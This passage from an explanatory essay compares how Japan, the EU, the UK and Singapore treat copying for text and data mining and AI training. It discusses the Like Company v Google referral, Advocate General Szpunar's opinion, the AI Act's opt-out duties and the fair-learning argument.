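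Contracts may matter more than the code for now. Many websites' terms forbid scraping, and Chambers notes that a site may sue for breach of contract even where copyright law allows the copying. Oh-Ebashi doubts that such terms always hold, because a user may not have agreed to them and a court could strike them down if they defeat the public purpose of the exception. According to a 2022 expert report, there is a significant possibility that a court would strike them down, depending on the facts of each case.

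Developers also have to ask whether Japanese law applies. The subcommittee considered it more likely to apply if the program collecting the training data runs on a server in Japan, or if a service sends output containing existing works to users in Japan. A company that trains in Japan can therefore rely on Article 30-4 for its copying, but the article does not protect output the company later shows to users in other countries.

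### Whose purpose counts?

The subcommittee treated AI as a tool and assigned responsibility to the people who use it, so the model's purpose does not count. This makes the test easier to apply because no one has to decide whether a program can enjoy a work.

The developer and the user each answer for their own acts, so the developer's purpose matters when it copies works for training, and the user's purpose matters when they put a work into the system. According to Chambers, someone who uploads a picture of a protected character to get the same character in a slightly different pose has a purpose of enjoyment and infringes. That does not make the training unlawful, because the developer may not have had that purpose.

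A test of purpose works poorly for a developer that does not want its model to reproduce works but knows that it sometimes will. According to Ueno, the subcommittee concluded that output overlapping with the training works does not ordinarily prove a purpose of enjoyment during training, but may be one factor if the overlap occurs "remarkably frequently". The subcommittee added "remarkably" after Ueno warned that, without it, companies might feel bound to prevent even frequent overlaps to keep the exception.

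A rightholder who cannot prove why the developer trained the model can still sue over its output. The user is normally liable for infringing output, but according to Chambers, a court may treat the company as the infringer if its model frequently produces such output, or if the company knew this was likely and did nothing. Technical safeguards reduce the company's risk of liability, while knowingly collecting training data from a pirate site increases it, even though the copying itself may have been lawful.

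Proving purpose is hard anywhere, and harder in Japan because claimants have no American-style right to search the other side's files before trial. The Principles-Code helps a little by letting rightholders who are preparing a lawsuit ask a company that has accepted the code whether the training data included particular web addresses. An answer could show that the company copied a work, but not why. A dataset of a few hundred drawings of one character suggests the purpose, but finding one drawing among billions of files is almost no evidence of it.

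## Where do the EU, the UK and Singapore draw the line?

The EU, the UK and Singapore all allow copying for automated analysis, but none of them applies Japan's test of whether anyone will enjoy the copied works. Depending on the country, their exceptions are limited by the technique used, the kind of organisation doing the copying, its purpose or how it obtained the works. Copying the same files for the same program can therefore be lawful in Singapore and infringing in the UK.

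### The EU: one rule for researchers, another for everybody else

Article 2(2) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text ..." to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Because the definition covers only automated techniques, a person who finds the same trends by reading is not mining. The definition does not mention the expression in the works or what people might read afterwards.

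The preamble explains why mining needs exceptions. Nobody needs permission to mine plain facts, and the exception for temporary copies, which Infopaq tried to use, still covers mining that makes only short-lived copies. But researchers who convert texts into a common format make copies that may last, and a university's journal subscription could forbid mining even though staff could read every article. EU lawmakers thought this legal uncertainty might weaken Europe as a place to do research.

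Article 3 therefore lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. These include universities, hospitals that carry out research, and public libraries, museums and archives. They may work with private companies and use those companies' tools, but an institute does not qualify if a company controls it and could get preferential access to its results. Researchers need lawful access to the works, which they have through a subscription, an open-access licence or free availability online. They may store the copies securely, for example so that others can check the results. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the lawful-access condition does not let publishers rule out mining in their contracts. Lawmakers saw no need to compensate rightholders because they expected an exception for research bodies to do minimal harm.

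Article 4 covers everybody else, including companies and government departments, whatever their purpose. Those making copies again need lawful access, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But the exception does not apply if the rightholder has reserved the right to mine. For online material, the reservation has to be machine-readable, and under the preamble both metadata and a website's terms and conditions qualify. For other material, a contract or a declaration may be enough. The opt-out has no effect on a university that relies on Article 3.

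Japan's government defended its exception on the ground that non-enjoyment uses cause authors no loss. The EU's lawmakers instead wrote that rightholders should remain able to license commercial mining, which assumes that such mining has a market and that authors could lose by it. Article 4 permits mining unless the rightholder opts out. Authors can opt out without proving harm, but the opt-out doesn't protect those who have never heard of it.

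The same division applies to contracts. Some of the sharing-economy platforms that Ducato and Strowel studied prohibited bots or mining in their terms. Such terms have no force against a university mining under Article 3, but they could serve as the opt-out against a company.

### The UK: non-commercial research only

Section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, added in 2014, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work", provided the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The copy must acknowledge its source unless that is impossible in practice. Passing the copy on or using it for anything else infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. A contract term that tries to stop the copying is unenforceable.

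Anyone can use section 29A, whether or not they belong to an institution. A retired engineer with a journal subscription may mine the journal for a research project, while in the EU the same person would have to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs. The British rule is stricter about commercial purposes. A university team working with a drug company could use Article 3 in the EU but might fail the British test, which requires non-commercial research to be the sole purpose.

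The UK's exception depends on whether the copying is for non-commercial research, whereas Japan's depends on whether the purpose is to enjoy the work. A hedge fund that uses a program to count worrying words in news reports therefore needs a licence in the UK, even though no one is reading the reports for enjoyment. A doctoral student who trains a program to write sonnets may not need one.

The test is also awkward to apply to a trained model. Section 29A restricts what people do with the copy, but a model can outlast the copies it was trained on and become part of a product. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that RELX, a journal publisher, asked for guidance making clear that anyone who commercialises a model trained under the exception must first license the works. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, thought that the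 exception could cover some training but not the whole life cycle of an AI system.

### Two attempts to widen the British exception

In June 2022 the UK government announced that it would let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it without further permission. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, presented the change as a way to promote AI and data mining for the public good. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *UK government to consult AI firms and creative sector* (2023), the exception would have covered commercial mining and the separate right that protects databases. Rightholders could not have opted out, and could only have controlled where they published and what they charged for access.

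Musicians and other creative workers fought the plan. Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining* reports that a House of Lords committee urged the government on 17 January 2023 to pause it immediately. On 1 February George Freeman, the minister responsible, told MPs that "these proposals were not correct". UK Music, an industry body, welcomed the remark in *Cross party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement*. In *Copyright*, a written answer to Parliament, Freeman (2023) promised that the government would instead work out a code of practice with developers and rightholders by the summer, but the two sides never agreed on one.

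In December 2024 the government tried again, with a consultation that set out four options:

- leave the law alone;
- strengthen copyright so that AI developers need a licence in every case;
- create a broad mining exception with no opt-out;
- create a mining exception with an opt-out, along with rules on transparency.

The UK government preferred the opt-out exception, which resembled Article 4 of the EU directive. Of 11,520 responses to its consultation, 81% favoured stronger copyright, 10% the existing law and 3% the opt-out exception, and the broad exception had the least support. The figures are a poor guide to public opinion because many responses repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated, but they do show how strongly the creative industries felt.

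Creators objected that the opt-out would be impractical, especially for illustrators and writers whose work appears on many sites they do not run. Several AI developers feared that it would be so easy that everyone would use it, leaving them with too little to train on. In its report of 18 March 2026, the UK government said that if most owners opted out, developers would still need licences, much as they do now, while if few did, the result would be close to a broad exception. Officials could not tell which would happen, and the government announced that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred way forward. It also set aside the broad exception for the time being.

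Many respondents who proposed alternatives suggested a fifth approach, a focused exception for research or for public purposes such as finding harmful material online. Some of them also wanted to treat analytical and generative systems differently, so that a laboratory could copy papers to look for new medicines, but a company could not copy songs to build a program whose songs compete with them. Such a rule would depend partly on what the copying is used to produce, which is not a test under section 29A. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life-science companies, argued instead that once someone has lawfully acquired information, their right to analyse it should not depend on whether a person or a program does the reading.

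Little had changed by December 2026, and section 29A was still the only exception in UK law written specifically for mining. In August the government replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data. It said it was still reviewing how creators could control their work online and would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work. On 13 October, after a government reorganisation had made it unclear who was in charge, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when a promised consultation on digital replicas of people's faces and voices, due that summer, would begin.

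### Singapore: commercial mining, with conditions on access

Singapore already has roughly the exception that British creators feared, and the UK report used it as the model for the broad option. Singapore's Copyright Act came into force in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Section 243 defines "computational data analysis" to include using a program to identify, extract and analyse information in a work, and using the work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of information. The Act's example of the second activity is training a program to recognise images. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) concludes that the main training of a generative model fits the wording about examples. Because the definition says "includes", other kinds of analysis may also qualify.

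Section 244, which LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis* reproduces in full, sets five conditions for copying:

1. The copier must make the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it.
2. The copier must not use the copy for anything else.
3. The copier must not supply the copy to anyone, except to have the results verified or for collaborative research or study related to the purpose of the analysis.
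4. The copier must have lawful access to the source. People who get round a paywall do not have it, and neither do people who break a database's valid terms of use to get in.
5. The source must not be an infringing copy, unless the copier does not know that it is one. If it came from a "flagrantly infringing online location", the copier must also show that they neither knew this about the site nor could reasonably have known it. Regulations can permit the use of infringing copies for particular purposes.

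Nothing in the list prevents a company from mining for profit. Rightholders cannot contract out of the exception, because section 187 voids any term that directly or indirectly excludes or restricts it. The minister who presented the bill told Parliament that contracts could otherwise remove almost all of the exception's benefit. Section 188 stops rightholders from avoiding the rule by choosing a foreign law for the contract.

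That leaves control over access as a rightholder's main protection, but access is hard to separate from use. A publisher may put its articles behind a paywall or forbid visitors to enter the non-public parts of its site. But a term that requires written permission before anyone makes a copy is probably void, because it makes mining depend on the publisher's consent. The Singapore Academy of Law concedes that on the internet most limits on access will also limit copying. Access matters at the moment of copying, so a company that has copied a free article may still analyse its copy if the publisher moves the article behind a paywall a week later.

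The Academy also found a weakness in the fourth condition. Singapore's courts regard a party as free to break a contract and pay damages, so access in breach of contract may not be "unlawful". The Act's illustration about database terms implies that such access is unlawful, but under Singapore law an illustration cannot change the rule it illustrates. The Academy recommends amending section 244 to settle the point.

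A robots.txt file has no legal force in Singapore, because it neither blocks a crawler nor forms a contract with its operator. The Academy thought it would be odd for Parliament to give such a file legal effect when a contract term imposing the same prohibition would be void. Article 4 in the EU takes almost the opposite approach and lets publishers opt out of text and data mining through a machine-readable notice.

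The limit on sharing copies also causes trouble for organisations without AI staff. A hospital, for example, might want to send its copies to a specialist firm for analysis, and section 244 does not clearly allow this. The Academy argues that such work may count as collaborative research, but recommends an express rule for outsourcing. In the UK, the hospital would need the copyright owner's permission to share the copies.

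### An idea that never reached the statute

The minister justified Singapore's exception in nearly the same terms that American scholars use for non-expressive use. He told Parliament that such analysis treats works as data points and leaves their "expressive nature" unused, so it does not harm their owners' reputations or commercial interests. But sections 243 and 244 do not require that expression go unused. The Academy argues that a program learning from a novel may have to use its word choice and word order, which are how an author expresses ideas. If the exception covered only unprotected elements, developers would also have to decide which parts of every text copyright protects. Singapore's courts consult ministers' speeches for limited purposes and do not let them override clear wording, so the Academy thinks a court would allow the use of expression.

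The Academy's argument is stronger. The Act itself includes image recognition as an example, and a program cannot learn to recognise paintings without taking in how painters painted them. But this means the minister's justification for Singapore's exception no longer holds. If a program may learn from an author's expression, someone has to explain why the program's writing does not harm the author.

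Japan and Singapore would treat a developer who trains a model to draw only characters like Mickey Mouse differently. Japan's exception would not apply, because the purpose is to let people enjoy the character. Singapore's exception would cover the training, because the pictures are used as examples to improve a program and none of the five conditions concerns what the developer wants the model to produce. Disney would have to sue over the drawings the model produces. The Academy accepts this and opposes requiring developers to build in safeguards against copying at the training stage, because such duties would burden small firms and soon go out of date.

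### One million articles under four laws

Suppose a company copies one million articles from the web to train a commercial chatbot. Of these, 200,000 carry machine-readable notices that reserve the right to mine them. Another 50,000 come from a pirate site that reposts newspapers' subscriber-only stories. The remaining 750,000 are free to read and carry no notice. The company has no licences, does all the copying on servers in the country whose law applies, and does not intend the chatbot to reproduce the articles. Lawyers disagree about whether training a generative model counts as mining under Article 4, so the EU answers below assume that it does.

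| | Japan | EU | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 free articles, no notice | Allowed | Allowed | Licence needed | Allowed |
| 200,000 articles with an opt-out | Allowed, unless the copying undercuts a database sold for analysis | Licence needed | Licence needed | Allowed, if the company did not get round a paywall or break valid access terms |
| 50,000 articles from a pirate site | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed, unless the company did not know and could not reasonably have known |
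| Copies the company may make | Up to 1,000,000 | 750,000 | None | 950,000, perhaps more |
| What decides the outcome | Whether anyone aims at enjoyment | Access and opt-out | Commercial purpose | Access and source |

In Japan the company's position depends on its purpose, and the 200,000 notices do not change that. Under the Japanese guidance, a robots.txt block matters only together with signs that the site sells, or plans to sell, a database for analysis. The UK government's summary of Japanese law is therefore misleading when it says that the exception does not cover material that a site restricts with robots.txt. Article 30-4 does not expressly exclude the pirated articles either.

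The EU answer on the pirate site is less certain than it looks. The preamble counts material that is freely available online as lawfully accessible, and the company could open the pirate's pages freely. But it would be strange if a pirate could make a newspaper's stories lawfully accessible by posting them, and in 2014 the Court of Justice held that the private copying exception does not cover copies made from unlawful sources. Singapore's lawmakers addressed the question directly.

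In the UK, the company needs permission for every article because its use is commercial. The notices and the pirate site make no difference. The exception for temporary copies does not cover a dataset that the company keeps on its servers.

A university might copy the same million articles to study how newspapers write about illness, with no plans to sell anything. In the EU it could use Article 3, under which the 200,000 opt-outs don't apply, and copy 950,000 articles. In the UK it could also copy 950,000, where the company could copy none. In Singapore and Japan the results barely change. The university's computers may do exactly what the company's did, so the EU and UK results depend on who is running the computers and for what purpose.

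None of these exceptions gives the company a general right to show the articles to its customers. If the chatbot reproduces a newspaper story, the newspaper can sue over that output even if the training was lawful. The Academy says Singapore may be a safe harbour for developing AI but not for deploying it. Article 4 and the British proposals likewise concern making copies, not publishing them.

The company could also move its servers. Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, so the company could copy 950,000 articles in Singapore and none in London, then offer the finished chatbot to British customers. Singapore's exception covers foreign articles, but only for copying done in Singapore, and the Academy doubts that a court elsewhere would accept it as a defence. The company would need that defence only if the newspaper could show that a copy was made elsewhere. Getty Images,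 a photo agency, dropped its British claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion after it struggled to prove that the training had taken place in the UK. Getty went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 after failing in the High Court, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Large AI firms told the British consultation that they train their foundation models abroad, usually in the United States. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, argued that developers will use British material whatever Parliament decides, and that a strict law only sends the economic benefit elsewhere. The Coalition has an interest in making this argument, but the Getty case supports its first claim. Section 29A tightly limits a small London firm adapting a model to a specialist task, but places very few limits on a large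 firm that can afford to copy overseas.

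## Is training a generative model text and data mining?

European lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive covers training generative models. If training counts as text and data mining (TDM), a company may copy all freely available articles whose publishers have not opted out and use them to build a commercial chatbot. If it does not, the company needs a licence for every article, as it would in the UK. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question in *Like Company v Google*, but it may well decline to.

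### The singer and the dolphins

One of Like Company's sites, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free, ad-funded news about Lake Balaton in Hungary. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts how the site reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article in Hungarian. Gemini described a 25-metre pool and criticism of the project, neither of which was in the article.

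Like Company sued Google in a Budapest court, alleging that Google had used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users between June 2023 and May 2024. Like Company relied on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the directive, which lets publishers control how internet services use their publications online. At the hearing, it confirmed that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

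The Hungarian court paused the case and sent the Court of Justice four questions, which arrived on 3 April 2025 according to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*. In simplified form they are:

1. Does a chatbot make a publication available to the public if its answer partly matches the text of a publisher's page, and does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
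2. Is training a language model an act of reproduction?
3. If so, does the TDM exception in Article 4 cover it?
4. If a chatbot shows a user text that matches a publication, has the provider reproduced that publication?

The Court held its hearing on 10 March 2026. The European Commission and several member states took part, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November. His view on training favoured Google, but he saw possible infringement in the chatbot's answers, the focus of Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

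The judges had not ruled by early December 2026. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that they often follow the Advocate General. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright professor at Stockholm University, wrote in The IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* that the judgment would probably come in 2027.

### Why the Court may not answer

The Court of Justice answers a national court's questions to help it decide a real dispute, so it rejects hypothetical ones. Szpunar advised the judges to reject questions 2 and 3 as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Even if it had, Article 15 covers only the online use of press publications, and in his view training is not an online use.

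Like Company's choice of right therefore mattered a great deal. The ordinary reproduction right also covers offline uses, so a novelist suing over training would not face Szpunar's second objection. But the novelist would still have to prove that the developer copied the book, which is difficult when developers keep their training data secret. Rosati notes that rightholders press for transparency rules mainly for this reason.

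If the judges follow Szpunar, nobody will have a binding answer on Article 4 until another national court sends a case with better evidence. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent copyright scholars, wanted the Court to hold back. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) complained that the Hungarian court had confused chatbots, language models and search engines, as well as training and the display of answers. The Society feared that a rash ruling would push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service and creators neither give real consent nor get a fair share of the money.

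In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) addressed the training questions anyway, in case the judges wanted to answer them. He warned that he would sometimes express "a provisional view only" on such matters and might refine it in later cases. His remarks on Article 4 therefore carry less weight than his advice on the chatbot's answers, which the Hungarian court needs to decide the case.

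### Szpunar's route to Article 4

He first concluded that training involves copying that the law restricts, both when developers collect and prepare the material and during training itself. Rosati had reached the same conclusion, arguing that EU lawmakers would have had no reason to write exceptions for mining if it did not engage the reproduction right.

Szpunar interpreted the TDM exception by its text, context and purpose, and concluded that it generally permits training on protected works.

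The directive's definition favours developers because it lists correlations among the kinds of information that mining may produce. A language model learns which words tend to follow which others, and those are correlations. The definition does not require a person to read the information, or the miner to stop once it has found it. Anyone arguing for a narrow reading has to rely heavily on the words "in order to generate information" and claim that a developer wants a chatbot rather than information.

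The context also supports this reading. Article 4, unlike Article 3, is not limited to research, so training a model for profit does not disqualify a company from the exception.

The directive's preamble deliberately includes language that each side can quote. It describes mining as a way to gain new knowledge and discover new trends, which sounds like research. It also describes companies and public bodies using mining to develop new applications or technologies, and a chatbot is plainly such an application.

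According to KIberblick's summary, Szpunar attached two limits. Developers must respect opt-outs, and they must have lawful access, so they may not copy from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get round technical protection. The lawful access limit makes it harder to argue that a pirate's page is lawfully accessible merely because anyone can open it. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) had interpreted lawful access loosely enough to let researchers use pirated files that are free to download.

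### Three steps, and the market behind them

Training that fits the wording of Article 4 must also satisfy the three-step test. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* doubts that the international version of the test applies to mining at all, because copies made for mining arguably fall outside the reproduction right in the treaties. That would not help a developer in the EU, because the 2019 directive applies the test to its mining exceptions. Szpunar found that training passes each step.

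Anyone may use Article 4 for any purpose, and a developer may use it to copy a large part of the open web. The best argument that it is still a special case is that it covers only one kind of activity and does not apply where the rightholder objects. How many works someone copies is a separate question from how many kinds of use the law allows.

**No conflict with normal exploitation** is the hardest step for developers. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, by the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), lists every statement that Szpunar makes about markets. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the revenue from it. If selling these licences is now a normal way to exploit a work, an exception that makes them unnecessary seems to conflict with normal exploitation.

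But the existence of the market does not prove that the law requires licences, because some developers buy them out of fear that it does. Rightholders can also preserve the market by opting out. Szpunar notes that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs. A developer that wanted to license a million articles from the web might have to trace thousands of owners, many of whom would be owed less than the cost of finding them.

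The requirement of no unreasonable prejudice allows some loss to authors, so the question is which losses count. Szpunar's premise is that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. A composer of advertising jingles might lose half her clients to a song generator that never copies her tunes. Her loss is real, but she would have no claim against a human rival who studied her jingles and took the same clients. Most members of Japan's expert subcommittee reasoned similarly about models that imitate an artist's style.

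Schrepel complains that Szpunar offers little evidence for his picture of the market. Of the 34 points that make a claim about the market, 18 cite no source. The others cite sources such as legal scholarship, American rulings, news stories and company blogs, but only one gives a figure, which Google disputes. Schrepel concedes that several of the claims are standard and that a missing footnote does not make a claim wrong. Still, the second and third steps are partly about economic effects, and nobody has shown the Court how large those effects are.

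### The case that training is something else

Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, and Tim Dornis, a law professor, acknowledge that most European lawyers would apply the text and data mining exception to training. They think this view is wrong because mining and generative training have different aims.

Their examples come from music. A program that works out a song's key or tempo, transcribes its melody, or identifies a hummed tune is mining because it discovers something about the music. A developer trains a generative model to approximate the probability distribution of its training data so that it will produce new data resembling it. Given the same 10,000 songs, the first program returns a table of keys and tempos, while the second returns another song. Suno, which sells a song generator, has told an American court that its training data includes "essentially all music files of reasonable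 quality" on the open internet, apart from those behind paywalls and passwords.

A related argument is that generative training uses authors' expression. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study commissioned for its members, found that such training does not match the TDM exceptions. As Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright calls for overhaul* summarises it, training reproduces and internalises the expressive elements of works instead of merely extracting knowledge from them. A program that counts how often a novelist uses the word "sea" can ignore word order, but a language model has to learn from it to write. The Court of Justice said in *Infopaq* that choosing and arranging words is what an author does. Even the Singapore Academy of Law, which favours a broad exception, thinks training may use authors' expression.

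The history of the directive also supports the critics. EU negotiators agreed on the text on 13 February 2019. The next day OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs. The negotiators had no occasion to consider what would happen to authors if anyone could get an article, picture or song from a machine trained on their work. Rosati replies that AI was already a consideration when they drafted the directive. That is true, but developers had mostly used machine learning to classify and predict, so it is weak evidence that lawmakers approved of machines that write.

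Finally, the critics reject Szpunar's view of competition. In *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, Nicola Lucchi and Dornis argue that a chatbot's answers can serve as "functional substitutes" for the works behind them. They accept that substitution alone does not make an answer infringe, but they would count it in the three-step test because it affects the normal exploitation of the works. They conclude that the test rules out using the TDM exception for generative purposes. On this view, the composer's lost clients matter because the generator could not have competed with her without first copying music at a scale no human rival could manage.

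Dornis co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. Their arguments still have to be judged on their merits, and some are better than others.

The argument from discovery is the weakest. Stober and Dornis take their account of mining from data-mining textbooks, but a judge has to apply the directive's definition, which is broader. They also say that nobody can directly use a modern generative model to discover patterns or extract knowledge. That is hard to accept for language models, which people use to sort documents, pull figures out of reports and compare contracts. The same model can also write a short story, so if the law classified training by what the model does afterwards, the same copying would be both mining and not mining.

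The argument from history is better, but the word "any" weakens it. Lawmakers who write "any automated analytical technique" usually expect techniques that they cannot yet name. In 1908 Justice Day could say that the American statute's wording did not cover piano rolls, but a European judge who wanted to exclude language models from Article 4 would have to narrow its wording.

The strongest arguments against treating training as mining concern expression and competition, but they weaken the case for an exception more than they show that the law's wording excludes training. The usual defence of machine analysis is that nobody receives the author's expression. That is unconvincing for a machine trained on that expression to write for the same readers. But EU lawmakers never relied on this defence for commercial mining, which they expected some rightholders to license. So training can count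 as mining and still hurt authors, who then have to rely mainly on the opt-out.

### What the AI Act adds

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which deals mainly with the safety of AI systems but contains two copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models. As *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) explains, Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way of identifying and respecting rightholders' reservations. It refers expressly to reservations under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive, which lets rightholders opt out of TDM. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a summary of the content used for training.

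This looks like strong evidence for Szpunar's side. If Article 4 did not apply to model developers, they would need permission anyway, so opting out under Article 4(3) would make little difference to them. Rosati considers the matter settled "for good", and her opinion carries some weight because, as Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) points out, the *Like Company* case cites her research.

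Stober and Dornis are unconvinced. They point out that the AI Act is essentially a product-safety law and was not meant to rewrite copyright. Its preamble also says that developers may use TDM techniques to retrieve and analyse content for large generative models, which is not quite the same as saying that training is TDM. A developer might mine the web to collect and filter a dataset, respecting opt-outs, and then use it in a way that needs a separate defence.

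Rosati's position leaves some room for this reading. She says that TDM is relevant to training but is not all of it, and that no EU exception covers "AI training" as such. A developer must match each restricted act to an exception and meet its conditions. She and the critics disagree less than it first appears, because both think that some things developers do may fall outside Article 4.

Even so, it would be odd for the EU to tell developers in detail how to respect opt-outs if training remained unlawful even when they did. Developers and rightholders have been acting on the assumption that opt-outs matter, and the Court would need a good reason to rule otherwise. The Act does not settle whether the copying satisfies the three-step test, though, or address whether the model's output infringes.

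The duty to publish a summary helps with the separate problem of checking whether developers have respected rightholders' reservations, and Szpunar referred to the summary in that context. If the summary is detailed enough to reveal a particular small website, it might also help the next claimant show that its articles were in the training data, which Like Company had difficulty doing.

### One act or two?

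Everything so far assumes that a court can judge training separately from what the finished model writes. At the hearing, Szpunar himself seemed to doubt this. Andres Guadamuz, a University of Sussex scholar who watched the recording, describes the exchange in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026). It began with a question about where Google had trained Gemini.

Szpunar was asking about the Rome II Regulation, the EU rules on which country's law governs harm that does not arise from a contract. Google's lawyers said that Hungarian law applied because Like Company was seeking protection in Hungary, but that it could cover at most Gemini's answers, not training that took place elsewhere. Szpunar then suggested that a court might have to look at all the actions that led to the infringement to find out where the damage occurred. He cited *Acacia*, a case about design rights.

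Google's lawyers objected that copyright is a bundle of separate rights, and that a court has to examine each act, such as printing a book or distributing the copies, on its own. They cited *Austro-Mechana*, a cloud storage case in which the Court had analysed the actions separately. Szpunar replied that the case concerned private copying and did not support the comparison.

Guadamuz found the suggestion alarming. In his view, training produces a model that contains no copies, so training and output do not relate to each other at all as printing a book relates to selling it. He instead compares them to copying a book in one country, reading it, and then reciting or summarising it in another. The recital may infringe, but it is a different act from the copying. He also worries that a court could treat every later use of a model as a continuation of its training, even when the output contains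 no protected expression.

His comparison depends on the claim that models contain no copies, which many lawyers dispute. Two of his other points are harder to answer. The same training may be lawful where it takes place and unlawful in the country where people use the model, so treating everything as one act would let one country's law prohibit copying that another country allows. Chatbots also often retrieve documents from the live web, so an answer may come from a page fetched seconds earlier rather than from the training data.

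Szpunar presumed that Gemini had used Like Company's articles to answer questions, but found nothing to suggest that Google had trained Gemini on them. Even a court that wanted to judge training and answering together would have had no evidence linking the answer about the dolphin story to the training.

By November Szpunar was treating training and the chatbot's answers as different issues. He considered whether EU law covers training outside the EU separately from whether it covers the answers. He asked whether Article 4 exempts the training copies, but judged the answers by how Gemini reached an article and how recognisably it reused the wording. Google's lawyers had argued for that separation at the hearing.

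Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that individual users, not the companies that provide the models, should be responsible for what the models produce. If that were right, training and output would clearly be separate acts, because different people would perform them. Szpunar, by contrast, would hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures against it. The same company may therefore be responsible for both training and output, under different rules.

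Whether training and generation count as one act or two matters a great deal for any law that treats machines and people differently. Suppose a developer copies 100,000 freely available short stories, none of them with an opt-out, and sells a program that writes short stories. If training is a separate act, the developer has only used a machine to analyse text, and Article 4 probably protects it. Each new story then infringes only if it reproduces an author's expression, so an author who only loses readers to the program has no claim.

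If training and output are one act, the developer copied the stories to supply people with stories to read. That is very hard to describe as machine analysis, because the machine processed the stories as a step towards people reading. Almost every commercial generative model would be in the same position, whatever its developer did about opt-outs. Moving the servers to Singapore would also help much less, since a Hungarian court could consider the copying abroad when judging a product sold to Hungarians.

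EU lawmakers addressed training abroad without merging the two acts. According to the AI Act's preamble, any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for respecting opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. Regulators enforce this duty, but it does not give an author in Budapest a copyright claim over copying in California.

Even when a court treats training and output as separate acts, outputs still matter to the analysis of training because of the three-step test. Readers never see the training copies, so apart from lost licence fees, those copies can harm an author's market only through what the model later generates. A judge who asks whether training conflicts with the normal exploitation of short stories must therefore either consider the model's stories or leave out most of the harm that authors complain about. Lucchi and Dornis would count those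 stories even when none of them copies anything. Szpunar's premise about competition supports excluding them, and a court that adopts it will much more easily conclude that training was only analysis.

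## Is a model's learning like a person's reading?

Advocate General Szpunar's premise about competition supports a broader argument made by AI developers. People may listen to a composer's jingles and then write their own without paying for what they learned. Developers argue that a company may therefore use a machine to do the same.

The comparison with reading excuses the copying on the ground that the machine does much what a reader does, which is almost the reverse of the theory of non-expressive use. A developer can consistently make both arguments only by maintaining that a model keeps what a reader keeps, such as facts, ideas, technique and style, none of which copyright protects.

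### Fair learning

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey gave the argument its best-known form in *Fair Learning*. A program has to copy a work to reach the facts and ideas in it, so a strict rule against copying would keep programs from using material that the law leaves open to every reader. Lemley and Casey therefore propose that judges ask what the copier wants from the work. A company that trains a car's camera on photographs of stop signs wants to know what stop signs look like, not how the photographers lit them. This argument doesn't depend on any resemblance between a neural network and a brain.

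They also argue that no developer could realistically license every work, and that requiring it would leave developers with narrower data and worse systems.

Lemley and Casey thought the question was harder when the developer wants the expression itself, as with a program meant to write songs like a particular singer's. Chatbots and song generators are much closer to that program than to the car's camera. Anyone defending them has to add that people learn from expression too. A crime writer learns how to plant a clue by studying other writers' sentences, and owes them nothing unless her own book copies theirs. On this argument, judges should look only at what the model produces.

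### "Any reader aspiring to be a writer"

The first American judge to rule on training a large language model largely accepted the comparison with human reading. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, who write novels and non-fiction, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) identifies these as Books3, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. Later Anthropic bought printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent central library and drew on them for training.

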